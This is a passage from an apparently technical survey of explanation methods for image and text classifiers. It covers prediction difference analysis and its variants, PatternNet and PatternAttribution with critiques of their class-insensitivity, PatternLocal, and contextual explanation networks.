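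None of this touches the classifier, and query access is enough as long as the answers include probabilities.

Two of the paper's extensions need more. One explains the class scores just before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities adding up to 1. For a photograph of an elephant, AlexNet's top three classes were all kinds of elephant, and their maps looked much alike before the softmax. After it, the classes compete, and the ears turned out to decide between them. The other extension explains hidden units, the neurons in the middle of the network, by the change in their activation:

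ADᵢ(z | h) = z(h) − E[ z(h) with hᵢ unknown ]

Here z is a neuron's value and h holds the values of an earlier layer, which may be the image itself. In GoogLeNet, this analysis revealed one group of units that responded mostly to animals' eyes and another that responded mostly to the background. Making these maps requires reading activations inside the network, so an interface that returns only class scores is not enough. The method still needs no gradients and doesn't change the weights.

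### Half a million queries per picture

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a ten-pixel window has 224 − 10 + 1 = 215 positions in each direction, which makes 215² = 46,225 windows. With ten samples for each window, explaining one prediction takes about 462,000 evaluations of the classifier. VGG took 70 minutes per image, or around 110 evaluations a second, and GoogLeNet took 30 minutes. The early version of the paper used 20 samples and reported half an hour for AlexNet, one hour for GoogLeNet and five hours for VGG.

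Other researchers reported similar or longer times. Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, estimated 172 minutes for VGG on a Tesla K80 graphics card, plus about five minutes to draw the samples. Gu and Tresp measured 87 minutes on the same type of card. A newer card that could evaluate 5,000 images a second would finish in about a minute and a half, but the method would still need the same number of queries.

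Zhou and Kainz cut the number of classifier queries by a factor of ten. They fill each window once, with the mean of the normal distribution, and query the classifier once. This replaces the average prediction over many patches with the prediction for the average patch. The two are equal for a linear model, and Zhou and Kainz argue that they stay close in a ReLU network if the replacements do not vary much. To check, they compared the single query with an average over 500 samples, using one fixed window on 200 images. For more than half of the images, AlexNet's probabilities were almost the same. They also tried a version that needs even less computation, replacing the queries with one forward and one backward pass, but it requires gradient access and its maps were too noisy to be of much use.

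They blame the small number of samples for much of the noise in the original maps. In a picture of a woman in a swimsuit, the original method gave the most importance to a stretch of wall. Their own method highlighted the wall only when they replaced the exact mean with the mean of ten samples. Zintgraf and colleagues, however, saw no significant difference with more than ten samples. Averaging over windows may explain part of the disagreement. Ten samples are few for one window, but a pixel away from the edge belongs to 100 windows, so its score draws on 1,000 altered images, though the wall example suggests that even this is not always enough.

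### Judging the maps by eye

The evidence in the 2017 paper consists of pictures. Zintgraf and colleagues chose most of them from a small set to show a range of behaviour, and an appendix adds 34 random images next to gradient maps. Some pictures suggest hypotheses about the networks. To recognise a balloon, AlexNet seemed to rely on the sky, whereas VGG seemed to rely heavily on the basket. VGG's second-ranked class was parachute, and they suppose that it had learned to tell the two apart by the basket. They did not test this, for example by editing the basket out of other photographs.

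Their medical example uses brain scans of 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people from a hospital in Amsterdam. The scans measure a property of brain tissue that tends to fall with microscopic damage. The researchers trained a logistic regression on a few slices of each scan, using 70 people from each group. It classified 69.3% correctly in cross-validation, compared with 50% for guessing. Explaining one scan with windows of 3×3×3 voxels (3D pixels) took around half an hour on an ordinary processor.

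Researchers in the field usually plotted the classifier's weights, which gives every patient the same picture. The prediction difference maps looked less scattered and differed from patient to patient. Both differences are expected for a logistic regression, because its log odds are a weighted sum of the voxels. A window's weight of evidence is therefore roughly its weights times the gap between the patient's values and the expected ones, and the sliding windows smooth the result. The maps combine the weights with information about the patient, but they cannot show that the classifier has found real signs of disease. Zintgraf and colleagues "claim no medical validity" for them and say that clinical use would need a better classifier.

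### Features that cover for one another

Removing one part of the input at a time fails when the input contains the same evidence twice. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the expression "1 OR 1". If either 1 is hidden, the answer is still certainly 1, so both get a relevance of zero, although the answer depends on nothing else.

Their solution is to measure a feature's effect in every combination of known and unknown features, and to average these effects using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly. With both values unknown, the chance of a 1 is 3/4. Knowing either or both raises it to 1, so each feature gets half of the 1/4 increase, or 1/8. In practice, the method measures only a sample of the combinations.

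Photographs usually contain redundant information. A 10×10-pixel window covers 0.2% of a 224×224-pixel image, and the rest of the object usually remains visible. Gu and Tresp removed one animal's head from a picture of two zebras and measured the probability that five networks assigned to "zebra". The probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.9995 for VGG and rose from 0.9985 to 0.9987 for ResNet, a more recent network.

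This looks somewhat worse than it is because Gu and Tresp subtract probabilities, which change little near 1. In log odds, VGG's drop is about 2.3 bits, or around half a bit after the 2017 paper's correction for extreme probabilities. But ResNet's rise has the wrong sign on any scale, and Gu and Tresp found that using the scores from before the softmax did not always help either.

Their alternative, contextual prediction difference analysis, keeps one patch and removes everything else. It enlarges the patch to the size of a full image, classifies it, and subtracts the result from the original prediction. The difference is the relevance of everything outside the patch, and it is divided equally among the other patches. For a toy classifier that takes the maximum of three features with values 1, 1 and 0, the ordinary method gives all three a relevance of zero, while the contextual method gives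 them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

This version needs no patch model, so it learns nothing. With the patch moving five pixels at a time, it needs fewer than 2,000 queries, and the time for VGG fell from 87 minutes to 43 seconds. In a test on 1,000 images, Gu and Tresp placed a small patch of constant colour over the spot each map ranked highest. Covering the spots chosen by the contextual method weakened the prediction more than covering those chosen by LIME or the original method. But the contextual method requires a classifier that recognises an object from an enlarged fragment, and Gu and Tresp say it is unsuitable for networks trained on centred objects such as handwritten digits. It also ranks a patch by how strongly the patch alone suggests the class, so it would give a low rank to a word like "not", which matters only through its neighbour.

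Another response is to measure the overlap directly. In "not bad", removing "not" lowers the score by 0.8 and removing "bad" lowers it by 0.4, but removing both lowers it by only 0.4. The two single effects add up to 1.2 because each includes the 0.8 that appears only when both words are present. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) classifies the score of a patch as its "full joint effect", so scores for different patches need not add up to any particular total. *PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) extends the method to calculate such interactions between any two separate groups of features, with computation that grows only linearly.

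### Better replacements

A normal distribution is a poor model of photographs. Its samples look like coloured noise that roughly matches the surroundings, and this noise may itself change a classifier's output. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which VGG19 identifies a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, with a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird lowers this to 0.19, but replacing a piece of background lowers it to 0.16. The map would then show the background as stronger evidence than the bird.

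Zintgraf and colleagues expected better generative models to improve the results but require more computation. Yi and colleagues built one called PatchSampler, a small neural network that predicts an 8 by 8 pixel patch from the 24 by 24 pixels around it. They trained it once, on the classifier's training images, and did not change the classifier. They also replaced the weight of evidence with the difference in log probability.

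To test the maps, they removed the highest-ranked pixels of 5,000 images step by step and recorded how fast the prediction fell. Their maps did better than those of the original method, whether the gaps were filled with grey or by a generative network. The second test matters because grey patches are themselves unnatural. With the rest of the method held fixed, PatchSampler also did better than the normal distribution, so the better patch model accounts for at least part of the improvement. An explanation took just under 30 minutes with eight samples per patch, and two samples gave almost the same map.

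The maps also showed some of the cues VGG19 relied on. For photographs of a swing, the person sitting on it contributed more to the prediction than the swing itself, and most training pictures of swings included a person. For some images in the class "Band Aid", the prediction depended on the printed brand name. Yi and colleagues tested this by erasing the letters one at a time, and removing a couple of them made the probability drop sharply.

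Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, fill larger gaps with a generative model conditioned on the rest of the image, and search for the regions whose replacement changes the decision most. They report more compact maps with fewer artefacts than blurring or noise produces. Yi and colleagues object that the generative model produces only one fill per gap, so it cannot give the average over alternatives that the formula requires.

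A drawback of realistic replacements is that a model filling in a dog's missing ear will probably paint another ear. The prediction then doesn't change, and the explanation assigns the ear no importance. Larger gaps allow more varied replacements, but the model may also add things that weren't in the original image. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to fill in removed pixels when testing explanations. It replaces at most half the image, because beyond that the generator often produces the requested class by adding another object.

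For text, a language model can replace the patch model. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) hide one word at a time and use BERT to list possible replacements with their probabilities. They run the classifier on every candidate with a probability above 0.00001, average the results weighted by those probabilities, and compute the weight of evidence from that average. In their example, a classifier rates the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a blank padding token lowers this to 0.890, which would give the comma a weight of evidence of 2.5 bits. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. The word "not" would lower the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives that word a probability of only 0.002, so it barely affects the average.

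On 500 movie review sentences, words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with the new method, against 0.175 with padding. The new method also did better in a test that replaced the highest-scoring words, with 0.497 against 0.528 (lower is better). That margin is small, and the test took its replacements from BERT, the same model that had produced the explanations. The result for neutral words is more convincing because the tags came from people, although the study's classifiers were only 73 to 86% accurate and may well react to a few words that they should ignore.

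## PatternNet and PatternAttribution: a learned direction for every neuron

LIME and prediction difference analysis change the input and query the model. PatternNet and PatternAttribution instead trace a prediction back through the network's layers. For every neuron, they first estimate a pattern, the direction in which the neuron's input tends to move when its output rises. Kindermans and colleagues posted their paper on these two methods in May 2017 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2018, so later papers cite it under either year. A citation to "Kindermans et al. 2017" can also mean *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, a separate 2017 paper with the same first author.

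### Two electrodes and a heartbeat

Suppose two electrodes record from a patient's scalp. The first picks up the brain activity of interest mixed with the patient's heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. A linear model can recover the brain activity by subtracting the second reading from the first, which means weights of 1 and −1. The second electrode's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although it recorded none of the brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses an example like this to warn brain researchers against reading weights as a map of the brain. A surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

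Kindermans and colleagues turn the same set-up into a test for explanation methods. They split the input x into a signal s, which carries the information about the output, and a distractor d, which does not:

x = s + d, with s = y · (1, 0) and d = ε · (1, 1)

Here y is the value the model should output and ε is random. If y is 0.5 and ε is 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the model computes 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. Different methods explain this output differently:

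| Explanation | First electrode | Second electrode |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the weights themselves) | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 2.5 | −2 |
| Attribution if the signal lay along the weights | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.5 | 0 |

The second row comes from the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. The third row follows from an assumption that Kindermans and colleagues find implicit in Guided Backpropagation and the older DeConvNet. Each of the last three rows adds up to the output of 0.5, so a correct total does not show that a method has found the signal.

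The weights do not point in the direction of the signal because they also have to cancel the distractor. If the heartbeat reached the second electrode twice as strongly, the best weights would be (1, −0.5), although the direction of the brain activity would be unchanged. If instead some of the brain activity leaked into the second electrode at half strength, the best weights would be (2, −2), which point in the same direction as the original weights. The direction of the weights here depends entirely on the distractor, so finding the signal requires data as well as weights.

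Haufe and colleagues also give a case in which the uninformative channel gets the larger weight. The first channel alone correlates with the correct class at 0.83, and the second at 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and the classifier's output correlates with the class at 0.92.

The first two rows of the table correctly show that the model uses the second electrode. If that reading rises by 1 while the other stays the same, the output falls by 1, so someone who wants to know what happens when the electrode breaks needs the weights. The second and fourth rows differ only in their baseline. Gradient times input compares the input with (0, 0), while PatternAttribution in effect compares it with (2, 2), a recording of the heartbeat alone. Only the first reading differs from that baseline, which the pattern makes it possible to estimate for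 each input. Integrated gradients would also give (0.5, 0) if someone supplied (2, 2) as the baseline, although Kindermans and colleagues say that no earlier method for deep networks, including integrated gradients, solves the example.

### Deriving the pattern

The model should produce the same output from the signal alone, so that w · s = y and w · d = 0, but this requirement isn't enough to tell good estimates of the signal from bad ones. The model also outputs 0.5 for (0, −0.5) and for infinitely many other points.

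Kindermans and colleagues therefore add a requirement about what is left over. If S(x) is the estimated signal, the remainder x − S(x) should contain no information about the output. They measure this with

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr( y, v · (x − S(x)) )

where v is the set of weights that best predicts the output from the remainder. A score of 1 means that no linear model can recover anything about the output from what the estimate left out. Suppose the heartbeat and the brain activity vary equally strongly. An estimate along the weights then leaves a remainder whose correlation with the output is 0.45, which gives a ρ of 0.55. The correct signal leaves only the heartbeat and scores 1.

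The pattern follows in two steps. The remainder has no correlation with the output if

cov[x, y] = cov[S(x), y]

For a linear neuron it is reasonable to suppose that the signal is a fixed direction a multiplied by the output, so S(x) = a · y. Substituting this gives cov[x, y] = a · var[y], and therefore

a = cov[x, y] / var[y]

In the example, the first reading's covariance with y equals the variance of y, and the second reading's covariance with y is zero, so a = (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues had already derived the formula for a by a different route, for brain imaging. Because y is the neuron's own output, estimating a pattern requires example inputs but no labels.

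Neurons followed by a ReLU need a more complicated version. Because the ReLU discards negative outputs, the weights only have to cancel the distractor for inputs that make the neuron fire. Other inputs can contain a different distractor, which the weights never learned to remove. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate one pattern for positive outputs and another for the rest. With E₊ for an average over inputs that make the output positive and E for an average over all inputs, the positive pattern is

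a₊ = ( E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y] ) / ( w · ( E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y] ) )

The denominator scales the pattern so that w · a₊ = 1. If input and output have the same linear relationship everywhere, the formula reduces to the simpler one.

Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018), in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, point out that the measure ρ detects signal left in the remainder but not distractor left in the estimated signal. For the electrodes, an estimate of (1.5, 1) contains the whole signal and half the heartbeat. It still scores a perfect 1 because the remainder is pure heartbeat. They propose a new measure that adds a term for how well the estimated signal predicts the output, but this term misses the leftover heartbeat too. The model's weights cancel the heartbeat in the estimate just as they do in the input, so the faulty estimate predicts the output perfectly and gets the top score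 on the new term.

### The altered backward pass

With the patterns in hand, explaining one prediction takes these steps:

1. Run the input through the network as usual, and record which ReLU neurons fire and which values the pooling layers select.
2. Start from the score of the chosen class, before the softmax, and set every other output to zero.
3. Go back one layer at a time as in ordinary backpropagation, but replace the weights w. PatternNet uses a₊, and PatternAttribution uses w ⊙ a₊, which multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the pattern. Neurons that did not fire pass nothing back.
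4. At the input, PatternNet gives an estimate of the signal, drawn in the image's own colour channels. PatternAttribution gives a score for each pixel's contribution.

The two methods agree about the electrodes because the first one has a weight of 1. If a third electrode recorded the brain activity perfectly but the model ignored it, its weight would be 0 and its pattern entry would be 1. PatternNet would assign it a signal of 0.5 because the signal appears there, while PatternAttribution would assign it 0. Therefore, only PatternAttribution fits the usual meaning of attribution.

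Because w · a₊ = 1, the entries of w ⊙ a₊ for any one neuron add up to 1, so the neuron passes on exactly the amount it receives. The total for the whole network can still differ from the class score because some of this amount reaches neurons that did not fire.

These steps leave the forward pass unchanged, but they require the weights, an altered backward pass, and a record of every neuron's inputs over a large set of examples. The examples should resemble the training data, since patterns from other data could separate signal and distractor differently.

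Maximilian Alber, a co-author of the original paper, later described how to program both methods in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019). PatternAttribution needs only a few more lines of code than PatternNet. The code takes a version of the network without its final softmax, so it explains the scores from just before the softmax. The model that makes the predictions does not change.

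The kinds of layers in the network are a more serious restriction. The original derivation covers linear and convolutional layers, ReLUs, max-pooling and softmax, which is all that VGG-16 contains. Alber lists other layers found in newer image networks, such as batch normalisation and merge layers that add the outputs of two branches. These may need new backward rules. Attention layers, which today's language models rely on, are harder still because they multiply activations by one another, so they are not well described as neurons with fixed weights. In each case the extra work goes into the explanation software, and the network can stay the same.

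Estimating VGG-16's patterns took a few hours, whereas training the network takes several days. Kindermans and colleagues report that measuring ρ took about 24 hours per signal estimator on a single graphics card, because it requires finding the best v for every neuron in the network. Users who only want explanations can skip this measurement.

### Tests on VGG-16

In the first experiment, Kindermans and colleagues measured ρ for every neuron in VGG-16. They estimated the patterns on one half of ImageNet's training images, fitted v on the other half, and reported results for 50,000 validation images. Random directions removed almost no correlation. The weights removed somewhat more in the first layer, but not much more than random directions in the higher layers. Learned patterns removed far more in every layer. The simple and two-part patterns were about equally good in all but one of the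 convolutional layers, and the two-part patterns were better in the dense layers at the end.

It is not very surprising that the learned patterns do well, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them by maximising ρ. The poor result for the weights is more informative, since it shows that the electrode problem also occurs in a real network. The problem probably occurs in most image networks, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and Haufe and colleagues show that weights can be used in place of patterns only if the input channels are uncorrelated.

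A second experiment tested whole saliency maps. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked them by total attribution, and replaced the top 100 one at a time, each with its average colour. If a map ranks the important patches first, the network's confidence should fall quickly. Confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, with the two-part patterns. Gradient times input came next, slightly ahead of the version that assumes the signal lies along the weights. The simple patterns did worse than both and beat only a random order.

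This last result fits the theory poorly. The simple patterns scored far better than the weights on ρ and nearly matched the two-part version in most layers, yet their maps were worse than those based on the weights. A good score for individual neurons therefore doesn't guarantee a good map. The comparison also left out LIME and prediction difference analysis, so it can't show that PatternAttribution beats the other learned methods.

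The remaining evidence is a visual comparison on six randomly selected images. PatternNet produced pictures close to the originals, including their colours, and PatternAttribution's maps looked crisper than those of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Harbecke and colleagues applied PatternAttribution to text. They trained a convolutional network to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, and it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms and misses) of 0.875. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, so they added up the attributions over each list to get a single score per word. Pairs of words with a clear sentiment received high scores, and common function words received low ones. Highlighted words always appeared next to other highlighted words, probably because the network's filters process two words at a time. The paper shows that the method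 runs on text, but its only evidence of the method's accuracy there is a few highlighted reviews, with no measurements.

### Maps that ignore the last layers

The most serious criticism came from Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) in *When Explanations Lie*. They examined eight methods that alter the backward pass and found that the maps from all but one, DeepLIFT, hardly depend on the network's later layers. Those layers determine the predicted class, so maps that hardly depend on them can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

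The problem comes from multiplying many matrices. Each step of a backward pass multiplies a list of relevance scores by a matrix that describes how one layer shares them out. Suppose a network has two neurons in every layer. The first neuron always sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second neuron sends 40% and 60%. After one layer, the split is 70 to 30 if the explanation starts from the first class and 40 to 60 if it starts from the second. After five layers, the splits are 57.2 to 42.8 and 57.0 to 43.0, so the two explanations are practically identical.

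Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens to nearly any long chain of matrices without negative entries. The product approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting list into a multiple of the same result. Saliency maps usually show relative values, so the later layers can then change only the overall sign. The proof covers deep Taylor decomposition and a popular variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, both of which pass back only positive relevance. They used that variant on VGG-16 to make one map for "Persian cat" and another for "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph. After they rescaled the maps so that each pixel could range from 0 to 1, the differences across the whole image added up to 0.000371.

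The proof does not cover PatternNet or PatternAttribution, whose matrices contain negative numbers. For PatternNet, Sixt and colleagues give another argument. A pattern is proportional to the neuron's weights multiplied by the covariance matrix of its inputs. This multiplication, which removes the heartbeat in the electrode example, also pulls any vector towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, so the patterns of different neurons in a layer become more alike. In almost every layer of VGG-16, the strongest direction in the pattern matrix was more than six times as strong as the second. Their derivation averages the output over positive cases only, whereas the original formula averages over all cases, so it describes the published patterns only approximately. They add that convergence may even be desirable for PatternNet, since its purpose is to recover the signal.

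They found no proof for PatternAttribution, which multiplies patterns by weights, and relied on measurements of one set of patterns. Three tests pointed the same way:

- They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The similarity score they used, SSIM, is 1 for identical images. It was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.
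- They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working down. This test comes from a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues. The converging methods gave similar maps even after some convolutional layers had lost their trained weights. In one example, randomising the last layer merely flipped the sign of PatternAttribution's map.
- They started the backward pass from pairs of random lists and measured how closely the results lined up on the way down. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, rose to at least 0.99 for the converging methods. PatternAttribution converged more slowly than PatternNet, but still exponentially.

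Ordinary gradients pass these tests because their matrices mix positive and negative numbers more freely. Sixt and colleagues also expect LIME, which doesn't use a backward pass, to avoid this problem.

PatternAttribution's maps did well when Kindermans and colleagues covered up patches, but they could have done so without depending on the class. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and covering it lowers the network's confidence in either case. Sixt and colleagues suggest that single-object images are one reason why few people had noticed the problem. A photograph with both a cat and a dog would be a much harder test. Until someone shows that PatternAttribution can tell the two apart, its maps are better evidence of where the network found something than of why it chose a particular label.

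### A reply: maps of what the network used

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept that such maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized. They argue that the maps show which information from the input the network used, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for each pixel.

Their argument starts with a network with one hidden layer and random weights. Each neuron's weights can be pictured as an arrow, with the arrows spread evenly in all directions. A neuron fires only if its arrow points to the same side as the input. Methods such as Guided Backpropagation also discard negative values on the backward pass, so they add up only arrows on the input's side, all with positive multipliers. With enough neurons, the sideways parts of these arrows cancel and the sum points in the input's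 direction. The map is then a copy of the image, and new random weights would produce the same copy. Zheng and colleagues extend the argument to deeper networks by showing that when one layer's result resembles that layer's activations, the next result resembles the input more closely.

Experiments on VGG-16 supported this. Maps from an untrained network looked more like the original photograph than maps from a trained one. The trained network's maps lost background details such as leaves and branches but kept the edges of a bird. The differences between the maps show which details the network learned to discard during training.

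Zheng and colleagues also removed weights from the upper layers instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in the dense layers. The maps lost much of their content, which the researchers take as evidence against the claim that later layers don't matter. However, removing so many weights may break the conditions of Sixt and colleagues' theorem, which excludes matrices with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles. The experiment shows that severe damage to the upper layers can change the map, but not that the map reflects ordinary differences between classes.

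Guided Backpropagation maps may help to identify unreliable predictions even if they fail to explain the choice of class. Zheng and colleagues fed the maps back into an image classifier as input. The classifier's original predictions were more often correct for images where this hardly changed its decision than for images where it changed the decision a lot.

How far this reply helps PatternAttribution is unclear. The analysis covers Guided Backpropagation, the related method RectGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, all of which filter out part of the ordinary backward pass. PatternAttribution changes the weights instead, so it doesn't fit the paper's definition of a filter. The interpretation suits PatternNet better, since PatternNet was meant to show the signal. For either method, accepting it means giving up the claim that the map explains why the network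 chose this class.

### Patterns without a backward pass

Patterns can also be used without backpropagation. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) applies the idea to LIME. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear surrogate near the input. It then calculates each feature's covariance with the surrogate's output over real training examples, giving more weight to those close to the input. The attribution is this covariance divided by the sum of the output's variance and a small constant, which is added for stability. The method needs training data and queries to the model, but no access to its weights or gradients and no changes to it.

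In the demonstration of PatternLocal, a model has to tell whether two hidden signals have the same sign. A distractor contaminates two of its inputs, and a third input contains only the distractor. LIME and the gradient both give the third input substantial importance, while PatternLocal gives it almost none. The proof that the third input's score is exactly zero uses covariances from the whole data set. If the neighbourhood is very narrow, the nearby examples vary about equally in every direction, and PatternLocal returns the surrogate's weights uncorrected. Like LIME, it therefore depends on the width of the neighbourhood.

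Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images that hide simple block shapes in noise, so the correct pixels are known. They mention that PatternNet and PatternAttribution had shown weaknesses on this benchmark, but leave both out of their comparison. PatternLocal clearly beat LIME, integrated gradients and the other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks. With shapes that moved and rotated over smooth noise, however, it did no better than two standard edge detectors, which don't use the model at all. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings against the known answers, which is impossible with a real model. They expect PatternLocal to work best where images line up from one example to the next, as brain scans do, and less well on ordinary photographs.

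## Models built to explain themselves: where the architecture does change

LIME, prediction difference analysis and PatternAttribution work on models that are already trained. A model can also be built to produce an explanation and use it to make each prediction. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) proposes models in which a neural network outputs the weights of a small linear model for each input. The linear model then makes the prediction, and its weights are the explanation.

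One test of contextual explanation networks (CENs) was to predict which groups of households in Uganda live below the poverty line, using satellite images and 65 variables from a living standards survey. The CEN derives weights from the images and applies them to the survey answers, so the same answer can count differently in a city and in a village. It could combine 16 linear models but nearly always used one of two. One was more common around the major cities and the other in rural areas, and they gave quite different weights to features such as a reliable water source or walls of unburnt brick.

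### One fit for the whole model

A CEN uses two sets of inputs. The context c can be anything a neural network can process, such as an image or a text. The attributes x are features that a person can understand. An encoder φ, which is an ordinary neural network with a new final layer, turns the context into a table of weights W and a list of intercepts b. A linear model then gives the probability of each class i:

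(W, b) = φ(c)

P(y = i | x, c) = softmax(Wx + b)ᵢ

With no further restriction, the encoder could produce an entirely different linear model for every input. Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore make it mix K linear models θ₁, …, θ_K from a shared dictionary:

φ(c) = Σₖ αₖ(c) θₖ, where every αₖ(c) ≥ 0 and they add up to 1

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise the average of −log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, cᵢ) over the labelled examples. LIME instead minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) for one input at a time, after the training of f has finished:

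| | LIME | CEN |
|---|---|---|
| What the linear model has to match | The outputs of f for altered copies of one input | The labels of all the training examples |
| When the fitting happens | For every prediction | Once, during training |
| What makes the prediction | f | The linear model |

In a companion paper, *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018) object that LIME's explanations are "never used to make the predictions in the first place". They also prove that, for a CEN with two classes, LIME recovers the network's own weights if it samples close enough to the input and fits the log odds, so the two methods can still agree. There is no such guarantee for other kinds of model.

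### Why a finished network has to be rebuilt

An ordinary classifier ends in a layer that outputs class scores, while a CEN's encoder outputs the weights of a linear model. Converting a finished classifier into a CEN therefore requires adding a layer that outputs these weights, along with the dictionary and the second input, and then training the new parts. It also requires removing the old final layer, because a prediction made directly by that layer would not depend on the explanation.

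A model built to explain itself can reuse part of an existing network. Al-Shedivat and colleagues had only 500 training examples for Uganda, so they started from an image network that had learned to predict how bright an area is at night. They froze its weights and trained only the layers on top. The result is still a new model, and the night-light network had made no poverty predictions to explain.

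A team that is about to train a network anyway needs little extra time to train one that explains itself. Training took 18.6% longer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and less than 2% longer on film reviews and on the Uganda data. Once the network was trained, each explanation took at most 0.07 milliseconds, compared with 22 to 77 milliseconds for LIME.

Accuracy did not suffer in these experiments. The table gives test errors in percent. For the two image tasks, the attributes are simple measures of the directions of edges:

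| Task | One linear model on the attributes | Standard network | CEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty in Uganda | 24.3 | 22.6 | 18.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 48.6 | 9.4 | 9.2 |

The lead over the standard network in Uganda is about six of the 142 test cases. On film reviews, a CEN that used topics as attributes had an error of 6.24%, compared with 7.33% for the best earlier network trained on the same labelled reviews. Models pre-trained on huge text collections had already reached an error of about 4%.

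The weights also exposed a mistake in the data. In a study of survival among seriously ill patients, Al-Shedivat and colleagues plotted the weights over time and noticed a variable that recorded whether the patient had died in hospital. They removed it because it revealed the outcome the model was meant to predict.

### Noisy and missing attributes

Al-Shedivat and colleagues base their main argument against explaining a model afterwards on two experiments with MNIST and film reviews. In the first, they added noise to the attributes but left the context clean. In the second, they kept only a random subset of the attributes. They used LIME to explain a standard network in terms of these attributes, trained CENs on the same attributes, and measured how well each method's linear models predicted the labels.

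LIME's linear models performed almost as well as the network they explained, even when the attributes were essentially pure noise. The CENs made more errors as the attributes got worse. Al-Shedivat and colleagues conclude that a CEN's high accuracy indicates that the attributes contain real information, whereas LIME can produce a convincing fit with attributes that contain none.

LIME's result is not very surprising, because LIME fits a separate model to every prediction, and the intercept alone can match a single number. The experiment is a good reason not to trust an explanation just because it reproduces the prediction. But this kind of noise rarely arises in ordinary uses of LIME, which takes its features from the input itself, such as words whose presence is not in doubt. Missing attributes are a more realistic problem, because superpixels cannot capture properties of a whole picture,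 such as a sepia tone.

### Accurate predictions from meaningless weights

A CEN's accuracy is only a useful warning if its predictions really depend on the attributes. Suppose the encoder reads the whole review "not bad", and the attributes record that both words are present. To give a positive score of 0.9, the linear model has to produce log odds of about 2.2 (in natural logarithms). Many sets of weights do this:

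| Intercept | Weight of "not" | Weight of "bad" | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 4.4 | −2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

Each row takes part in the prediction and adds up correctly, and this review's label gives no reason to prefer one row to another. In the last row, the encoder alone determines the prediction and the words contribute nothing. A small dictionary makes such arbitrary weights less likely, because the same few linear models have to work for many reviews, but it does not rule them out.

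Al-Shedivat and colleagues describe the extreme case. If the context is enough to predict the label, a powerful encoder may learn to pick one linear model for positive examples and another for negative ones. The choice of model then reveals the label, and the model's weights are meaningless. They propose an extra training term that rewards the network for keeping the label uncertain when only the weights are known. In Uganda, this uncertainty was 0.77 bits for one of the two linear models and 0.72 for the other, out of a maximum of 1. The choice of model therefore did not fully determine the label, although 0.72 bits is only the uncertainty of an 80 to 20 split.

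They also prove a lower bound on how much the attributes contribute to accuracy:

contribution ≥ (H − 1) / log₂(number of classes) − ε

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits and ε is the error rate. With two classes, H cannot exceed 1, so the bound is never above zero and guarantees nothing for tasks like Uganda or film reviews. Their experiments are more informative. They estimate that adding the attributes to the context removed 10 to 20% of the errors on MNIST and 40 to 60% on film reviews, even without the extra term. On MNIST, the encoder could evidently account for most of the performance by itself.

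The design is most convincing when the context and the attributes are separate, as in the Uganda example. There the survey answers affect the prediction only through the linear model. If an answer changes and the images stay the same, the log odds change by exactly the amount its weight implies, which LIME can't guarantee. In a film review, however, deleting a word also changes the context, so the encoder may produce different weights, in which case the old ones no longer predict the effect.

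### Making the weights behave

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a similar formula:

f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

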